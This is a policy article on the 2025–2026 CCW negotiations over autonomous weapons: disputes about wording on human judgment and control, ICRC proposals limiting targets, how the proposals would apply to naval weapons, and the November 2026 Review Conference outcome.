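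The word order in "control and human judgment" was a compromise. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", which Israel disliked because it suggested that people must keep control of the weapon while it operates. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine's control of itself. The new order was adopted, and the sentence about direct or indirect control helped make it acceptable.

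The practical measures would affect supervisors more. The drafts included limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to also keep a guarantee that the system cannot change its own targets or mission without human involvement, and a way to switch the weapon off.

These drafts don't reliably show what survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human judgment and control. France said that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were among the issues still to be settled.

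### What this would mean for a ship's gun

The agreed elements are not binding, so no navy has to change anything yet. If states made them binding, they would probably cover Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. According to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record shortly before the report's adoption that the description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, so defensive weapons would not be exempt.

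In den Bosch also explained that a weapon falls outside the category if the human attackers have picked out a particular formation as the target, but not if they have chosen only a class of targets from which the system picks. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

A sailor would not have to approve each shot. Control can be indirect, and delegates with views as different as Norway's and Israel's accepted that people need not control the weapon constantly. They disagreed about what people must still be able to do once the weapon is running.

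Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Singapore said this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law calls for one.

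Norway's reading is more convincing. It doesn't require the impossible of a sailor with two seconds to act, but it does require that the officer who hears about the helicopter be able to switch the gun off. Israel wanted the text to allow for control through measures taken before use, and objected to requiring a human determination each time. That approach would work until the radio message about the helicopter arrived. Pakistan also distinguished care, which is how a person behaves, from capacity, which is what a person is able to do. A diligent supervisor whose radio link is dead exercises care but lacks capacity.

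### Where the Red Cross would go further

The ICRC told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions.

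One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

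The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from the draft. Norway and Nigeria agreed. Norway called the limit a practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent, because the weapon would need new authorization after a certain number of shots.

The table applies the main proposals to the two cases from the previous section: a close-in gun during a missile raid in empty sea, and four armed uncrewed vessels that fire at fast boats in a busy shipping lane. The verdicts are inferences from the proposals' wording.

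| Proposal | The gun | The four vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Control may be indirect | Satisfied by the captain's limits | Satisfied only if the limits keep ferries and fishing boats out |
| People can apply a new judgment during operation | Satisfied while a sailor can switch it off | Fails if an enemy jams the link |
| Limited number of engagements | Could leave the ship undefended late in a large raid | Makes the team look again after a few boats |
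| Only objects that are military by nature | Satisfied | Fails: a speedboat is military only through its use |
| No targeting of people | Satisfied | Probably satisfied, because the profile describes boats |

The most useful rule here is the one that limits targets to objects that are military by nature. It permits the weapon that navies most need and rules out the one most likely to kill a fishing crew. Its weakness is that it controls only what a weapon is supposed to hit. It would not have stopped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they believed they were firing at a missile, which is military by nature.

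None of these proposals sets a minimum veto time or a maximum number of weapons for one supervisor. The ICRC itself pointed out that the draft measures contain no specific thresholds, even for area or duration. A navy could comply with all of them and still have one officer supervise four vessels with 15 seconds to veto an attack.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

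The 42 shared the view that the draft text was ready for negotiation. The Cove describes them as advocates of "meaningful human control", which is slightly misleading as a summary of their statement because the draft they endorsed used "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had already called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

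Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Austria had argued in September that states needed legal clarity, that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate, arguing that armed forces were already testing and deploying such weapons.

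The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. Their reasons overlap but are not identical:

- The United States rejects "human control" as a legal standard. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that American delegates said existing law does not require it and that it could restrict legitimate capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September they asked for several more years of expert work and for states to exchange information about their practice.
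- Russia sees no convincing case for new limits and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It accepts that human control helps forces comply with the law but wants each state to choose its form.
- Israel considers existing law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. It treats human control and judgment as possible ways of complying with the law, and not as rules in their own right.

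The American wording would require less of a navy than Norway's, because an officer can act in good faith and with care even at a console that gives her no time to find anything out.

The conference works by consensus, so these objections stopped the proposal. Anews, a Turkish news channel, reported that the compromise gives the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is still an option.

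Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The same states can block a protocol in 2028. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly, where no single state can veto a resolution, as another place to start negotiations. A treaty made that way might be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and the states whose navies have the most automatic weapons could stay out.
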